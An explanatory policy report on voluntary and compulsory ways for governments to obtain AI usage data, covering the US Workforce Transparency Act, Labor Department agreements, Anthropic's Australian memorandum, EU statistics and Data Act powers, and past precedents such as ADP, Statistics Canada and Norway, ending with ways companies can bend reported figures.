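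The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) says that participants would continue to submit data "on a regular cadence." The bill sets no interval, so a company could report once, in a good year, and then stop.

#### Who would run it

The Secretary of Labor would run the program through the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in coordination with the Census Bureau. Within 180 days of enactment, the Department of Labor would have to issue regulations on how far companies must aggregate and anonymize their data, along with guidance on reporting formats, privacy methods and definitions. It would also maintain a free online database and report to Congress every year.

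Because the guidance on formats would be non-binding, a company could take part using its own format, and the department would have to combine figures that count different things.

The bill also sets up a working group to improve public labor data that combine workers' ages and occupations, so economists can see how AI affects people starting their careers. This may be its most useful provision, because it would improve the government's own data even if no company took part.

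### What companies could leave out

The bill's definition of reportable data excludes anything an AI company "has contractually defined as confidential." Another clause forbids a company from submitting information it has promised to protect in a contract or its own policies. There is a good reason for these exceptions, since hospitals and law firms negotiate strict terms and their AI company would otherwise have to break its contracts or not take part. But AI companies write their own policies and standard contracts, so they can largely decide what is exempt, and they don't have to disclose what they left out.

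Suppose an AI company handles 70 million consumer interactions and 30 million enterprise interactions a day. Coding makes up 10 percent of the consumer interactions and 50 percent of the enterprise ones, or 22 percent overall. If the enterprise contracts forbid disclosure, the company will report 10 percent.

Requiring the company to state that it had excluded 30 percent of its interactions would be a small change, but it would make the omission much less harmful. Readers could then work out that coding's true share was between 7 and 37 percent. That range is wide, but it would stop anyone from treating 10 percent as the figure for the whole company.

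### Combined figures without names

The department may not attribute the data it publishes to any company. Suppose coding is 40 percent of interactions at company A, which handles 10 million a day, and 10 percent at company B, which handles 90 million. The combined share is 13 percent. If each company sends only its shares, the department can't calculate the combined share, and a simple average would give 25 percent.

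If company A then leaves, the correct combined share falls from 13 to 10 percent, although nobody has changed how they use AI. An outside economist would see only the drop. Economists can correct for missing companies, as they do when they reweight a payment firm's customers, only if they know which companies' customers the data cover. The department would know this and could make the correction, but nobody outside could check its work.

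The bill forbids attributing data to companies, but it doesn't seem to forbid naming the participants. The department could list them with the date each joined or left and an estimate of their combined share of US use, which would let readers spot the false drop. This would work badly with very few participants, however. If only one company joined, every published figure would be attributable to it, so the database might have to stay empty.

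Submissions would also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The data would already be anonymous when they reached the department, so the exemption would mostly protect companies' commercial interests. It would prevent researchers from checking the published totals against what companies sent.

### Refusals and false reports

Federal agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" against a company that chose not to report, meaning they could not assume it had something to hide. Without this clause, a government buyer might favor AI companies that report, which would give companies a mild incentive to join. The clause probably wouldn't stop BLS from estimating a missing company's use, since an estimate isn't a penalty.

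The bill's protection covers only a company that "elects not to make submissions," although the sponsors' summary describes it as covering inferences from a company's "participation." The bill also doesn't limit the government to statistical uses of the data, so a regulator could in principle ask the department for a company's figures. BLS could use existing confidentiality law to promise that the data will be used only for statistical purposes, as it does for its surveys. Writing that promise into the bill would give companies a better reason to participate than the current text does.

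The bill's only penalty is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The department can ask for one if the Secretary determines that a company has knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government, and that law would probably apply too, but it also requires proof of intent.

Most errors would be unintentional. A company might never notice that its classifier was overstating the share of usage devoted to coding. The department would have no power to inspect the logs, test the classifier or demand a correction, so deliberate misrepresentation would also be hard to detect unless an employee reported it.

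### The supporters' case and the bill's progress

According to the bill's findings, AI is currently changing tasks and skills more than it is eliminating occupations, and policymakers lack timely, standardized information about it. *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson among the supporters.

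OpenAI's head of US and Canada policy, Chan Park, said the bill would give a clearer, privacy-preserving picture of how people use AI, so that policy could be based on evidence instead of speculation. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, emphasized that the sharing would be secure, voluntary, aggregated and anonymized. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about layoffs, called the bill an important first step but warned that "we cannot stop there."

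The companies' support is the best argument for the bill. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported, the database would cover a large part of American chatbot use within months of the first rules. A compulsory law would face more opposition in Congress and perhaps in court. But a company can support a voluntary bill without committing to report, and none of the companies specified in its statement what it would send.

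Another stated purpose of the bill is to reduce "fragmentation across States." A company that operates nationwide would prefer one federal format to 50 state ones. However, the bill does not override state laws, so any state could still require its own reports.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and there is no public sign that it has moved since. LegiPlex's bill-tracking page, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), reports no companion bill. In July, one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing at which its leaders promoted a different bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. That bill would add questions to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data voluntarily, and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).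 The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

### The Labor Department's existing agreements

The Labor Department has started collecting company data without a new law. Acting Secretary Keith Sonderling said in August that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). He explained that the government "does not have the data." He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing theirs, and said the department would publish the findings.

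The data go to the AI Workforce Hub, a research project that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for in 2025. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, including Microsoft, Walmart, Ramp, and many recruitment and workplace software firms such as Indeed and Workday. Anthropic is not among them. The page does not specify what each partner will supply, how often, or for how long. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said many of the companies had never shared data this way, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026).

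The hub weakens one argument for S. 4476, since the department can evidently get data by asking. The bill would still add a public database, rules for anonymizing data, and a legal basis that a new administration couldn't drop as easily as a memorandum. A task force run by the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, has proposed a middle option in which BLS would operate a permanent partnership that combines government, business and education data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Both organizations are founding partners of the hub.

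All these plans are open to what *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from the business research group The Conference Board, calls selection bias, because firms whose workers are affected in sensitive ways may decline to share. Suppose 20 of 100 large employers have cut jobs because of AI. If 15 percent of those 20 take part, along with 60 percent of the other 80, the department will have data from 51 employers. Only three of them, or 6 percent, will have cut jobs, compared with 20 percent of all 100. Reweighting by industry and size wouldn't fix this.

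### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Australian industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra on April 1, 2026. Anthropic said it would share data from its Economic Index to help the government track AI adoption and its effects on workers, according to a Reuters report by Jose.

The signed text, published by the Australian Government (2026), is vaguer. It says the two sides will cooperate by "drawing on" the index to examine AI's effects on productivity, the economy and society. It singles out natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services, but specifies no dataset, schedule or recipient. It describes itself as a statement of intent without legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements. Since the index is already public, Anthropic could keep its promise without sharing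 any new data.

Data collection does not seem to have been a priority for Australia. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for ministers released under freedom of information law, lists three aims for the meeting: encouraging Anthropic to invest, recognizing the signing of the memorandum, and stressing the importance of managing AI's effects. The briefing compares the memorandum to a "head agreement," under which government departments might later negotiate details on matters such as AI safety and public servants' use of AI. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) is not on its list of agencies consulted.

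The details remain unclear. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released a file containing a document called "Engagement Architecture," but withheld the document's contents under an exemption for internal deliberations.

Anthropic has published figures about Australia, though it might have done so without the memorandum. Its country brief, based on data from February 2026, put Australia's share of global Claude use at 1.6 percent, 4.1 times the country's share of the world's working-age population and the seventh-highest ratio of any country (Anthropic). It had published a similar brief on India on February 16, six weeks before the signing (Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026)).

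Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australia ranked first by July, with more than six times the use its population would predict. If Anthropic calculated the ratio the same way both times, Australia's share of Claude use rose by about half in a few months. Australians may have started using Claude much more, or use may have grown more slowly elsewhere. During this period, Anthropic also changed how it samples conversations, which could have affected the figure. The government could distinguish between these explanations if it had monthly counts of Australian users and messages, which the index leaves out.

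The index is also poorly suited to studying the four chosen sectors, because its task labels don't identify a user's industry. A useful study would need data on business customers' industries, and no such study seems to have appeared yet. The ABS would be the natural partner because it already receives spending totals from banks every month, and the memorandum allows separate agreements on specific subjects.

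Similar agreements elsewhere have mostly covered other things, such as Anthropic's arrangements with government safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan to test models for dangerous abilities. When Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, it said the work would also draw on the Economic Index. Apart from the US Labor Department's memorandums, no published agreement seems to give a government regular access to AI usage data that isn't already public.

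### What happens when people can refuse

The best evidence on how voluntary reporting affects data comes from two countries that tried making a compulsory household survey voluntary. US households are legally required to answer the American Community Survey, which covers work, income and housing in detail. In 2003, the Census Bureau tested a voluntary version at the request of Congress, and the share of households that replied by mail fell by more than 20 percentage points.

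The Bureau follows up by phone and then sends interviewers to a sample of the households that still haven't answered. These efforts made up for most of the loss, and the overall response rate fell by only about four percentage points. But they are expensive. If mail replies fall from 600 to 400 per 1,000 households, the number needing follow-up rises by half, from 400 to 600. The Bureau estimated that a voluntary survey would cost at least $59 million more per year for the same precision.

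For 2011, Canada replaced its compulsory long census form with a voluntary National Household Survey. The government argued that people shouldn't face fines or jail for refusing to answer personal questions. The head of Statistics Canada, Munir Sheikh, resigned in protest.

| Year | Survey | Households that received it | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Compulsory long form | One in five | 94% |
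| 2011 | Voluntary survey | One in three | 69% |
| 2016 | Compulsory long form | One in four | 98% |

Statistics Canada expected a lower response rate, so it sent the voluntary survey to more households. As a result, about 23 percent of all Canadian households answered in 2011, compared with about 19 percent in 2006. The results were less reliable, however, because the people who chose to answer could differ from those who didn't. The agency withheld results for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities, mostly small ones, because too many people there had not answered. The change also added about C$22 million in costs. A new government restored the compulsory form for 2016.

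Anyone who collects AI data through voluntary reporting could make the same mistake about size. The size of a dataset gives no information about the companies that refused to contribute, although ten billion conversations from three willing companies will look more impressive than a survey of 20,000 firms.

Refusals are in some ways a bigger problem for voluntary company data than for voluntary surveys. When a household refuses, the Census Bureau can send an interviewer or adjust the weights of similar households. But there are only a handful of large AI companies, and data from the others can't substitute for OpenAI's. On the other hand, an agency needs to persuade only a few companies, and each one that agrees provides data on millions of users.

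### How the ADP arrangement ended

ADP, the largest US payroll processor, handles pay for about a fifth of the country's private-sector workers. From at least 2018 it gave the Federal Reserve anonymized payroll records, which Fed economists used to build weekly measures of employment. These were especially valuable in 2020, when they showed employment falling by 21 percent by late April, because the official figures were only monthly.

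In October 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ADP had stopped sharing the data. It stopped shortly after Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, mentioned the data in a speech in late August, although the reports did not establish that the speech was the reason. The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, reportedly asked ADP to resume. The Fed was without the data when a government shutdown began on October 1 and delayed the official job figures. Later that month ADP began publishing its own weekly estimate of job growth, but the Fed no longer had the detailed records its economists had used to calculate their own estimates.

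ADP appears to have broken no law or contract. It had shared valuable records for years and could stop when it chose. Any company that reported under S. 4476 or the Labor Department's memorandums could also stop, unless the memorandums contain terms that the department hasn't published. A voluntary agreement could at least guarantee long notice before a company stops reporting. Governments using Google's mobility reports had no right to such notice.

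The Fed could use the official employment survey once the shutdown ended, but if an AI company left a voluntary program, the government would have no official count of AI use to replace the company's data.

### Why companies join

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar figures and have paid to sample, label and anonymize conversations, so sending the results to a government would cost them little more. An ordinary employer would have to do much more. The Conference Board notes that firms would need to coordinate legal, personnel, technology and privacy staff and protect trade secrets and personnel records. This is one reason to expect more data from AI companies than from the businesses that use their products.

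Companies also gain influence over how governments measure them. The Conference Board advises employers to watch how the Labor Department defines AI use and job impacts, because those definitions may shape later policy. A company that supplies the first data will probably influence those definitions. If "interaction" is defined as a conversation rather than a message, for example, the official figures will show less coding, and lawmakers may worry less about programmers' jobs.

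Governments offer goodwill in return. Amodei met Australia's prime minister on the day of the signing, and the ministers' briefing described Australia as a great place for Anthropic to invest. The memorandum rules out preferential treatment in government purchasing, grants and regulation, but access to ministers is valuable to a company looking for data center sites.

Companies that publish usage data also benefit from publicity. Ramp, a payments company, gets good marketing from news reports that compare its index with the Census Bureau's survey. Companies have less reason to publish figures that make them look bad, such as falling use or a rise in harmful requests, so an agency should ask for those figures at the start, before anyone knows the results.

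Some companies may also volunteer data to avoid being forced to report it. The Conference Board advises employers to treat the Labor Department's effort as an early signal of where policy is heading, and Warner has sponsored a bill that would make companies report AI-related layoffs. When Statistics Canada's long-form census was compulsory, 98 percent of people answered it. An agency that can credibly threaten to require data will probably get more from volunteers than one that has promised never to hold a refusal against them.

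## Compulsory reporting

Reporting is compulsory when the law lets an agency penalize a company for refusing. Many statistics agencies have this power over ordinary business surveys. Since December 2024, agencies in the European Union have also been able to demand records that companies keep for their own purposes, which could include AI usage data. There is no public record of any agency using the new power, and the fines for refusing are small.

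### The EU's request procedure

A 2020 survey of Europe's statistics offices found that most already used private data such as supermarket scanner records and phone data. Many offices said their legal right to such data was limited or ineffective, according to Statistics Poland's *Updated summary of the ESS questionnaire on legal access to privately-held data* (2025). Some companies argued that existing statistics laws did not apply to big data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)402* (2023), which accompanied its proposal for a common rule, noted that conditions also differed between member states.

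The result was *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under this regulation, Eurostat might, for example, seek monthly figures from an AI company on how many people in each member state use its chatbot, how many messages they send, and for which tasks.

#### The necessity test

A national statistics office normally makes the request. Eurostat can make it instead if the national offices concerned agree that this is more efficient, for example because the company operates across the EU, as most large AI companies do.

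Eurostat would have to show that the data are strictly necessary for European statistics, and either that it cannot get them by other means or that reusing them would considerably reduce the burden on businesses. The company could object that Eurostat already surveys firms and households about AI every year. Eurostat could reply that surveys cannot supply message or token counts because people cannot report how many they used.

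It would be harder to justify compulsory reporting as a way to reduce the survey burden on firms. If 150,000 firms each spend ten minutes a year answering questions about AI, they spend a total of 25,000 hours. AI companies' records would save that time only if Eurostat stopped asking the questions. Eurostat would still need the questions to count the firms that don't use AI, because those firms don't appear in AI companies' records.

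The regulation also creates a category of "statistics under development," which agencies may publish, if labeled, before the statistics meet every quality standard. An agency could therefore request data for an experimental AI series.

#### The request and the three months of talks

The request must specify the data, the statistical need, the schedule and how the company should provide the data. The agency can't ask for more detail than the statistic requires, and in principle it can request only non-personal data. It can request personal data only in specific circumstances, and only in categories listed in a separate law on the subject. Messages linked to an account are personal data, so Eurostat could ask for totals but not for conversations.

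It is unclear whether the regulation covers totals by task. It applies to data that companies have obtained "as a result of their activity." An AI company counts messages in the course of running its service, but it has no count of messages about bankruptcy until it runs a classifier. It could argue that the law doesn't oblige it to create new data. The regulation does provide for payment when a request needs "a specific processing service," which suggests that companies can be required to do some extra work, though the courts would have to decide how much.

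The company must supply the data free of charge. Member states may pay for the processing unless their own law prevents it. When Eurostat makes the request, it must offer reasonable compensation for processing. If labeling a sample of messages cost the company $500 a month, Eurostat would offer roughly that amount, regardless of the data's commercial value.

The two sides then have three months from the first request to reach an agreement, which can cover how the company will protect its users and its trade secrets. An agency would negotiate the most important details at this stage, such as which messages count and who writes the code.

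#### The second request and the fine

If the talks fail, or the company breaks the agreement, a national office can send a second request with a binding deadline. Eurostat instead needs a formal decision, which must give the company at least 15 days. If Eurostat sent its first request on February 1, 2027, and the talks ended without agreement on May 1, it could require the data by May 16.

The Commission can fine a company up to €25,000 for intentionally or negligently failing to supply the data, or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading data. The maximum rises to €50,000 for a repeat offense within three years. Even if the Commission could treat each missed month as a new offense, the fines for a year of refusals would total at most €575,000. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €10 billion would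 be 6 percent of its revenue, or €600 million.

Member states set the penalties for refusing a national office, and these may be higher. They may also differ between countries, which is another reason for Eurostat to handle the largest companies itself.

A company determined to keep its figures secret could pay the penalty for not reporting. The legal duty would matter more to a company that is willing to report but has promised its business customers confidentiality, because such contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A compulsory request could therefore cover enterprise use, which the Workforce Transparency Act would let companies leave out.

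#### Who is covered, and whether anyone has been asked

The regulation's definition of a data holder is broad enough to include any AI company. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are generally exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million, but an agency can still approach one if the nature and volume of its data are of special interest. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary that Eurostat could address. A company with no office in the EU would be much harder to fine, and unlike the Digital Services Act, the regulation does not require it to appoint a legal representative there.

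The statistics offices' early plans did not focus on AI. The agenda for an April 2025 meeting on the new power, set out in Statistics Poland's *High-Level Meeting of Directors-General and Presidents of NSIs* (2025), listed smart meters, websites, payments and phones as the likely sources. Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026) explains the power but gives no example of its use. Agencies don't have to announce requests, so some may be in private talks.

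In the Council of the EU's *2025 Council conclusions on EU Statistics* (2025), ministers encouraged the agencies to use their new access to private data but also stressed the need to reduce the burden on businesses. The Commission has until December 27, 2029 to evaluate how the power has worked.

### Powers in France, Britain and the United States

France has used a similar power successfully. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets the economy minister order companies to send data from their databases to the official statistics service for a compulsory survey. The minister must first consult the companies and publish a feasibility study. In 2017 the minister ordered large food retailers to hand over their checkout data, which the statistics office, INSEE, has used in its consumer price index since 2020. The order worked despite small maximum fines, the same as the EU's. But supermarkets had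 supplied prices to INSEE's staff for decades, and AI companies have no such history with a statistics agency.

Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the UK Statistics Authority, the parent body of the Office for National Statistics, to demand information from medium-sized and large companies. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offense punishable by a fine. In practice the statistics office tries to reach an agreement first.

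US law is narrower. Title 13 lets the Census Bureau compel answers to its main annual and five-yearly business surveys, but gives it no general power to make companies hand over copies of their records. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is voluntary.

| Law | What an agency can demand | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/3018 | Company records, in principle without personal data | Up to €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat, if Eurostat made the request |
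| French Digital Republic Act | Data from company databases, for a compulsory survey | Up to €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat |
| UK Digital Economy Act | Information held by companies that are not small | A criminal fine |
| US Title 13 | Answers to compulsory Census surveys | Up to $500, or more under general sentencing law |

The Census Bureau could add a question to its compulsory Annual Integrated Economic Survey asking AI companies how many tokens they processed for customers in each industry. The Bureau would need approval from the White House budget office, but probably not a new law. The answers would arrive once a year, well after the year had ended, so they would be too slow to track AI use month by month. They would still make a good benchmark, which AI statistics lack.

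American AI companies are probably already required to report some figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis requires US companies to report their foreign sales of certain services, including software and cloud computing, every quarter if those sales exceed $6 million a year. The reports cover revenue, so they don't show how many people use the products or what they use them for.

### Emergency requests under the Data Act

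The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives public bodies a right to privately held data in cases of "exceptional need." Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* describes two kinds. In a public emergency such as a health crisis, an agency can request even personal data, with identities removed or coded. For other public tasks, including official statistics, it can request only non-personal data, and only after it has tried every other way to get the data, including offering to buy it at market rates.

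A sudden wave of AI-related layoffs probably would not count as a public emergency. The second route would suit AI statistics better, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to abolish it and keep only the emergency route. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on their position on simplifying the EU's digital rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the law changes.

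Eurostat would keep its own procedure even if the Data Act were limited to emergencies, because Regulation 2024/3018 is a separate law. That regulation would then be the main EU route to private data for routine statistics.

### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. OpenAI already publishes this figure for ChatGPT's search feature to comply with this rule.

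| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The EU has about 450 million people, so the latest count equals roughly 41 percent of the population. Unlike OpenAI Signals, it also gives outsiders an absolute number they can follow over time.

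The count is still a poor measure of AI use. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it covers only search, a fraction of what people do with ChatGPT. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so the count will rise if OpenAI makes it search more often, even if nobody uses the product more.

Comparison with a Eurostat survey also suggests that OpenAI's number isn't an exact count of people. The survey found that 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74, or about 108 million, used generative AI in 2025. OpenAI counted 120 million users that summer for one feature of one product. Some of the difference may come from children, people over 74 and growth between the survey and the end of the summer. OpenAI may also count someone twice if they have two accounts or use two devices without logging in, and some survey respondents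 may have used AI without realizing it. OpenAI warns readers not to rely on the number for anything other than legal compliance.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. One of these duties is to break down user numbers by member state. A statistical agency could compare ChatGPT's count for each country with its own survey and see whether the gap is stable. If it is, the company count could help estimate use between surveys.

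The designation also gives approved researchers a right to request OpenAI's internal data, but only to study systemic risks such as harm to minors or elections. A statistics agency could not use this right to find out how many accountants use ChatGPT. Other researchers can use only data that are public on the service, and ChatGPT conversations are mostly private.

### How a voluntary deal became law

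Compulsory reporting can follow a voluntary agreement, as it did for holiday rentals. Official tourism statistics mainly covered hotels and other establishments with at least ten beds, so they missed most of the apartments that people rent through websites. In March 2020 the European Commission announced that Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Tripadvisor had agreed to give Eurostat data on bookings. The companies sent totals that did not identify hosts or guests, and Eurostat began publishing the results in 2021 as experimental statistics. By 2024 the statistics covered about 850 million nights a year.

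The figures on booked nights were easy to combine because each night is booked through only one platform. Token counts are also easy to combine if the company that runs the model counts them, but user counts are harder because one person may use several platforms.

In April 2024 the EU adopted Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since May 20, 2026. It requires rental platforms to send national authorities the number of nights and guests for each listing, its address and, if the host must register, the registration number. Most platforms report monthly, but small ones with fewer than 4,250 listings report quarterly. Statistics offices can also use the data.

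The push for the law came mainly from cities, not statisticians, because cities wanted to enforce limits on short-term rentals and could not do it with totals. Similarly, New York collects ride-hailing records as a condition of a license, and the records also make good statistics. If AI companies ever have to report detailed usage, the reason may likewise be regulation, perhaps of safety or electricity use. A statistics agency should therefore try to influence the definitions in such laws while legislators are writing them.

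The voluntary stage was still useful because it gave Eurostat a data series for five years before the law applied, and it gave the platforms and the agency time to learn how to combine their records. The platforms also had a reason to cooperate in 2020, since cities were already demanding much more.

### Norway's grocery receipts and Canada's bank records

Agencies have been less successful when they demanded records about individuals. In 2022 Statistics Norway ordered the country's main grocery chains to send it all their receipts, and the payment processor Nets to send its card transactions. A receipt shows what someone bought, and a card payment shows the account used. By matching the two on time, place and amount, the agency expected to link more than 70 percent of grocery purchases to a household. It wanted to replace a burdensome survey in which people write down everything they buy.

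The Norwegian Data Protection Authority prohibited the collection in 2023. Norway's statistics law allows Statistics Norway to demand data, but the regulator found that the law was not a clear enough basis for such an intrusive project, and that the benefits did not justify monitoring what most of the population eats. The regulator did not object to Statistics Norway's long-standing use of scanner data without buyers' identities to measure prices.

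In October 2018, Global News reported that Statistics Canada intended to obtain the bank transactions of 500,000 households a year without asking them. The agency wanted the records from nine financial institutions and planned to remove names after linking the transactions to other data. After a public outcry, it suspended the project before collecting any transactions.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported on the case in December 2019. He found that the bank project would have exceeded the agency's legal authority if it had gone ahead as designed. In an earlier project, Statistics Canada had obtained the credit histories of millions of people from a credit bureau. The Commissioner found that project lawful, but he considered both projects far more intrusive than the agency had shown to be necessary. Statistics Canada agreed to redesign them.

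A legal power to demand records may not survive a challenge if the records are personal enough. Chatbot conversations are more revealing than grocery receipts, so a plan to link them to households would almost certainly fail the same tests. The EU's regulation avoids the problem by limiting most requests to non-personal data. As a result, an agency can't match AI use to a person's job or income unless another law allows it or the person consents.

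Canadians learned about the bank project from a news report, and the agency then had to defend a plan it had not explained. An agency planning to request AI usage data should therefore publish the proposed data fields and a privacy assessment before it approaches any company.

### Asking employers about AI layoffs

Compulsion can also produce nearly useless answers. New York requires larger employers to notify the state before a mass layoff. In March 2025 it began asking on the form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoff. Employers who say yes must specify the technology, such as AI or robotics. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had said yes.

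None of the 160 companies answered yes, more likely because employers prefer to give other reasons, which the state can't easily prove wrong, than because AI played no role in any of these layoffs. If 2 percent of the companies had cut jobs because of AI, the same share as in the Census Bureau's survey, and all had answered honestly, the chance of no yes answers would be about 4 percent (0.98 to the power of 160). But companies that file layoff notices are more likely than average to have cut jobs for any given reason. If the true rate among them were 5 percent, the chance would fall to less than one in 3,000.

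The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025, would require more detailed reports. Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some large private companies would report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). The reports would cover the number of workers laid off because of AI, positions left unfilled, people hired and workers retrained. The department would have six months to decide which private companies to include.

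The bill would apply to employers, so an AI company would have to report on its own staff but not on its customers' use of its products. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for agencies to report AI-related job cuts*, the department could collect the information by revising an existing survey or running one with the Census Bureau.

Counts are better than New York's yes-or-no question, and asking about unfilled jobs would reveal changes that never appear in a layoff notice, but the attribution problem remains. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer service workers. Over a year, 150 of them leave and it replaces none, while sales fall by 10 percent and a chatbot takes over some of the calls. The company could attribute all 150 lost positions to AI. It could also attribute 100 to lower sales and 50 to AI, or argue that it would have cut all 150 without AI. An auditor could not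 prove any of these answers false.

Reporting laws work better when they ask for facts that companies already record, such as an AI company's token count for July or the number of people on an employer's payroll. Economists with both sets of data should judge whether AI caused a change in the payroll. A law could therefore require AI companies to report use and leave employers to report jobs, as they already do for unemployment insurance.

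### Trade secrets

An AI company's strongest objection to compulsory reporting would be that its total usage is commercially sensitive. The EU regulation requires agencies to protect trade secrets, to use the data only for statistics, and not to share them outside the European statistical system without the company's agreement. But agencies can give researchers access to confidential data that identify a company only indirectly, and in a market with three large AI companies, removing the names would do very little to hide which company the data came from.

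Confidentiality rules may also stop an agency from publishing what it collects. Agencies commonly withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. Suppose three AI companies process 70, 25 and 5 trillion tokens a day in a country. If the agency publishes the total of 100 trillion, the second company can subtract its own 25 trillion and learn that the largest processes at most 75 trillion, which is about 7 percent above the true figure. An agency that requires a margin of at least 10 percent would have to withhold the national total.

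EU law allows an agency to publish such a figure if the company agrees or if a specific EU law permits it. A company required to hand over its data could therefore block publication of the total by refusing consent. Any law meant to produce AI statistics should state which totals the agency may publish, perhaps after a six-month delay to make them less useful to competitors.

### Small providers

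Exempting small companies saves them a lot of work and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. If five companies handle 95 percent of a country's tokens and 200 small ones handle the rest, including the small ones would require 41 times as many reports to raise coverage from 95 to 100 percent. The agency could instead survey 20 of the small companies every other year and estimate the rest.

The exemption does more damage to figures on who uses AI. When a small software firm builds an AI company's model into a product for dentists or builders, only the small firm knows the end customers, and it would not have to report. An agency could use the EU's exception to approach the few such firms that dominate a trade, but it would have to find them first.

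Compulsory reporting could also favor the largest AI companies if it applied to every company. OpenAI could assign two people to the task with little effect, while a company with 60 employees, just above the EU's limit, would need 3 percent of its staff to do the same. An agency can reduce this difference by asking smaller companies only for a total and the largest for the full breakdown.

### Models that no company can meter

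Developers have no record of how people use the models they release for download, so no legal power can make them report it. An agency could instead send its request to the cloud platforms that host such a model. A platform that charges by the token can count tokens, while one that only rents out computers knows how many hours a customer used them but not what the customer ran.

Unreported use can distort the trend as well as the level. Suppose a country uses 100 trillion tokens a day, of which AI companies and cloud platforms process 85 trillion and firms process 15 trillion on their own machines. A year later, total use has grown by 20 percent to 120 trillion, but firms now process 35 trillion themselves. The AI companies and cloud platforms would still report 85 trillion, and the official series would show no growth.

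The law could even cause some of the shift, if customers move sensitive work in-house to keep it out of official figures. An agency can detect the shift only by asking the firms that use AI. It could add two questions to a compulsory business survey: whether the firm runs AI models on its own or rented computers, and roughly what share of its AI work is done that way. If the share rises from one year to the next, as in the example, the agency should warn readers that the token series understates growth.

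## How companies and governments can bend the figures, and how to check them

A company can mislead the public while reporting only accurate numbers. An agency that uses company records has to tell this apart from mistakes and reasonable choices. It also has to watch its own government, which can distort the surveys the agency would use to check the companies.

### Six ways to shape an indicator

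The simplest way to bend the figures is to choose a flattering measure. In OpenAI's 2025 paper, for example, work messages fell as a share of the total but more than tripled in number. A company could publish the share to calm worries about jobs, or the number to impress business customers.

A company can also move the line between categories such as helping people and replacing them. Suppose that in 100 work conversations, users hand over the whole task in 35, hand it over and then make one correction in 20, and work through it with the AI in 45. If the company counts one correction as collaboration, it will report that AI took over the task in 35 percent of conversations. If it doesn't, the figure is 55 percent, and the headline changes from "mostly helping" to "mostly replacing."

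A company can get a similar effect without changing any definition by leaving out a product. Agents are the products most likely to do a whole task alone, so a company that publishes figures only for its chatbot will show less replacement.

Because AI use is seasonal, a company can exaggerate growth by choosing which months to compare. A chatbot popular with students could show strong growth from July to October every year, even if its use never rose from one October to the next. A company could also delay publishing figures for a bad quarter until it has good news to publish alongside them.

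Switching classifiers can move a reported share by several percentage points. A company can therefore shape the figure by testing equally accurate classifiers and adopting the one that gives the most convenient result, even though each is defensible. It can also stop publishing just before the results turn bad.

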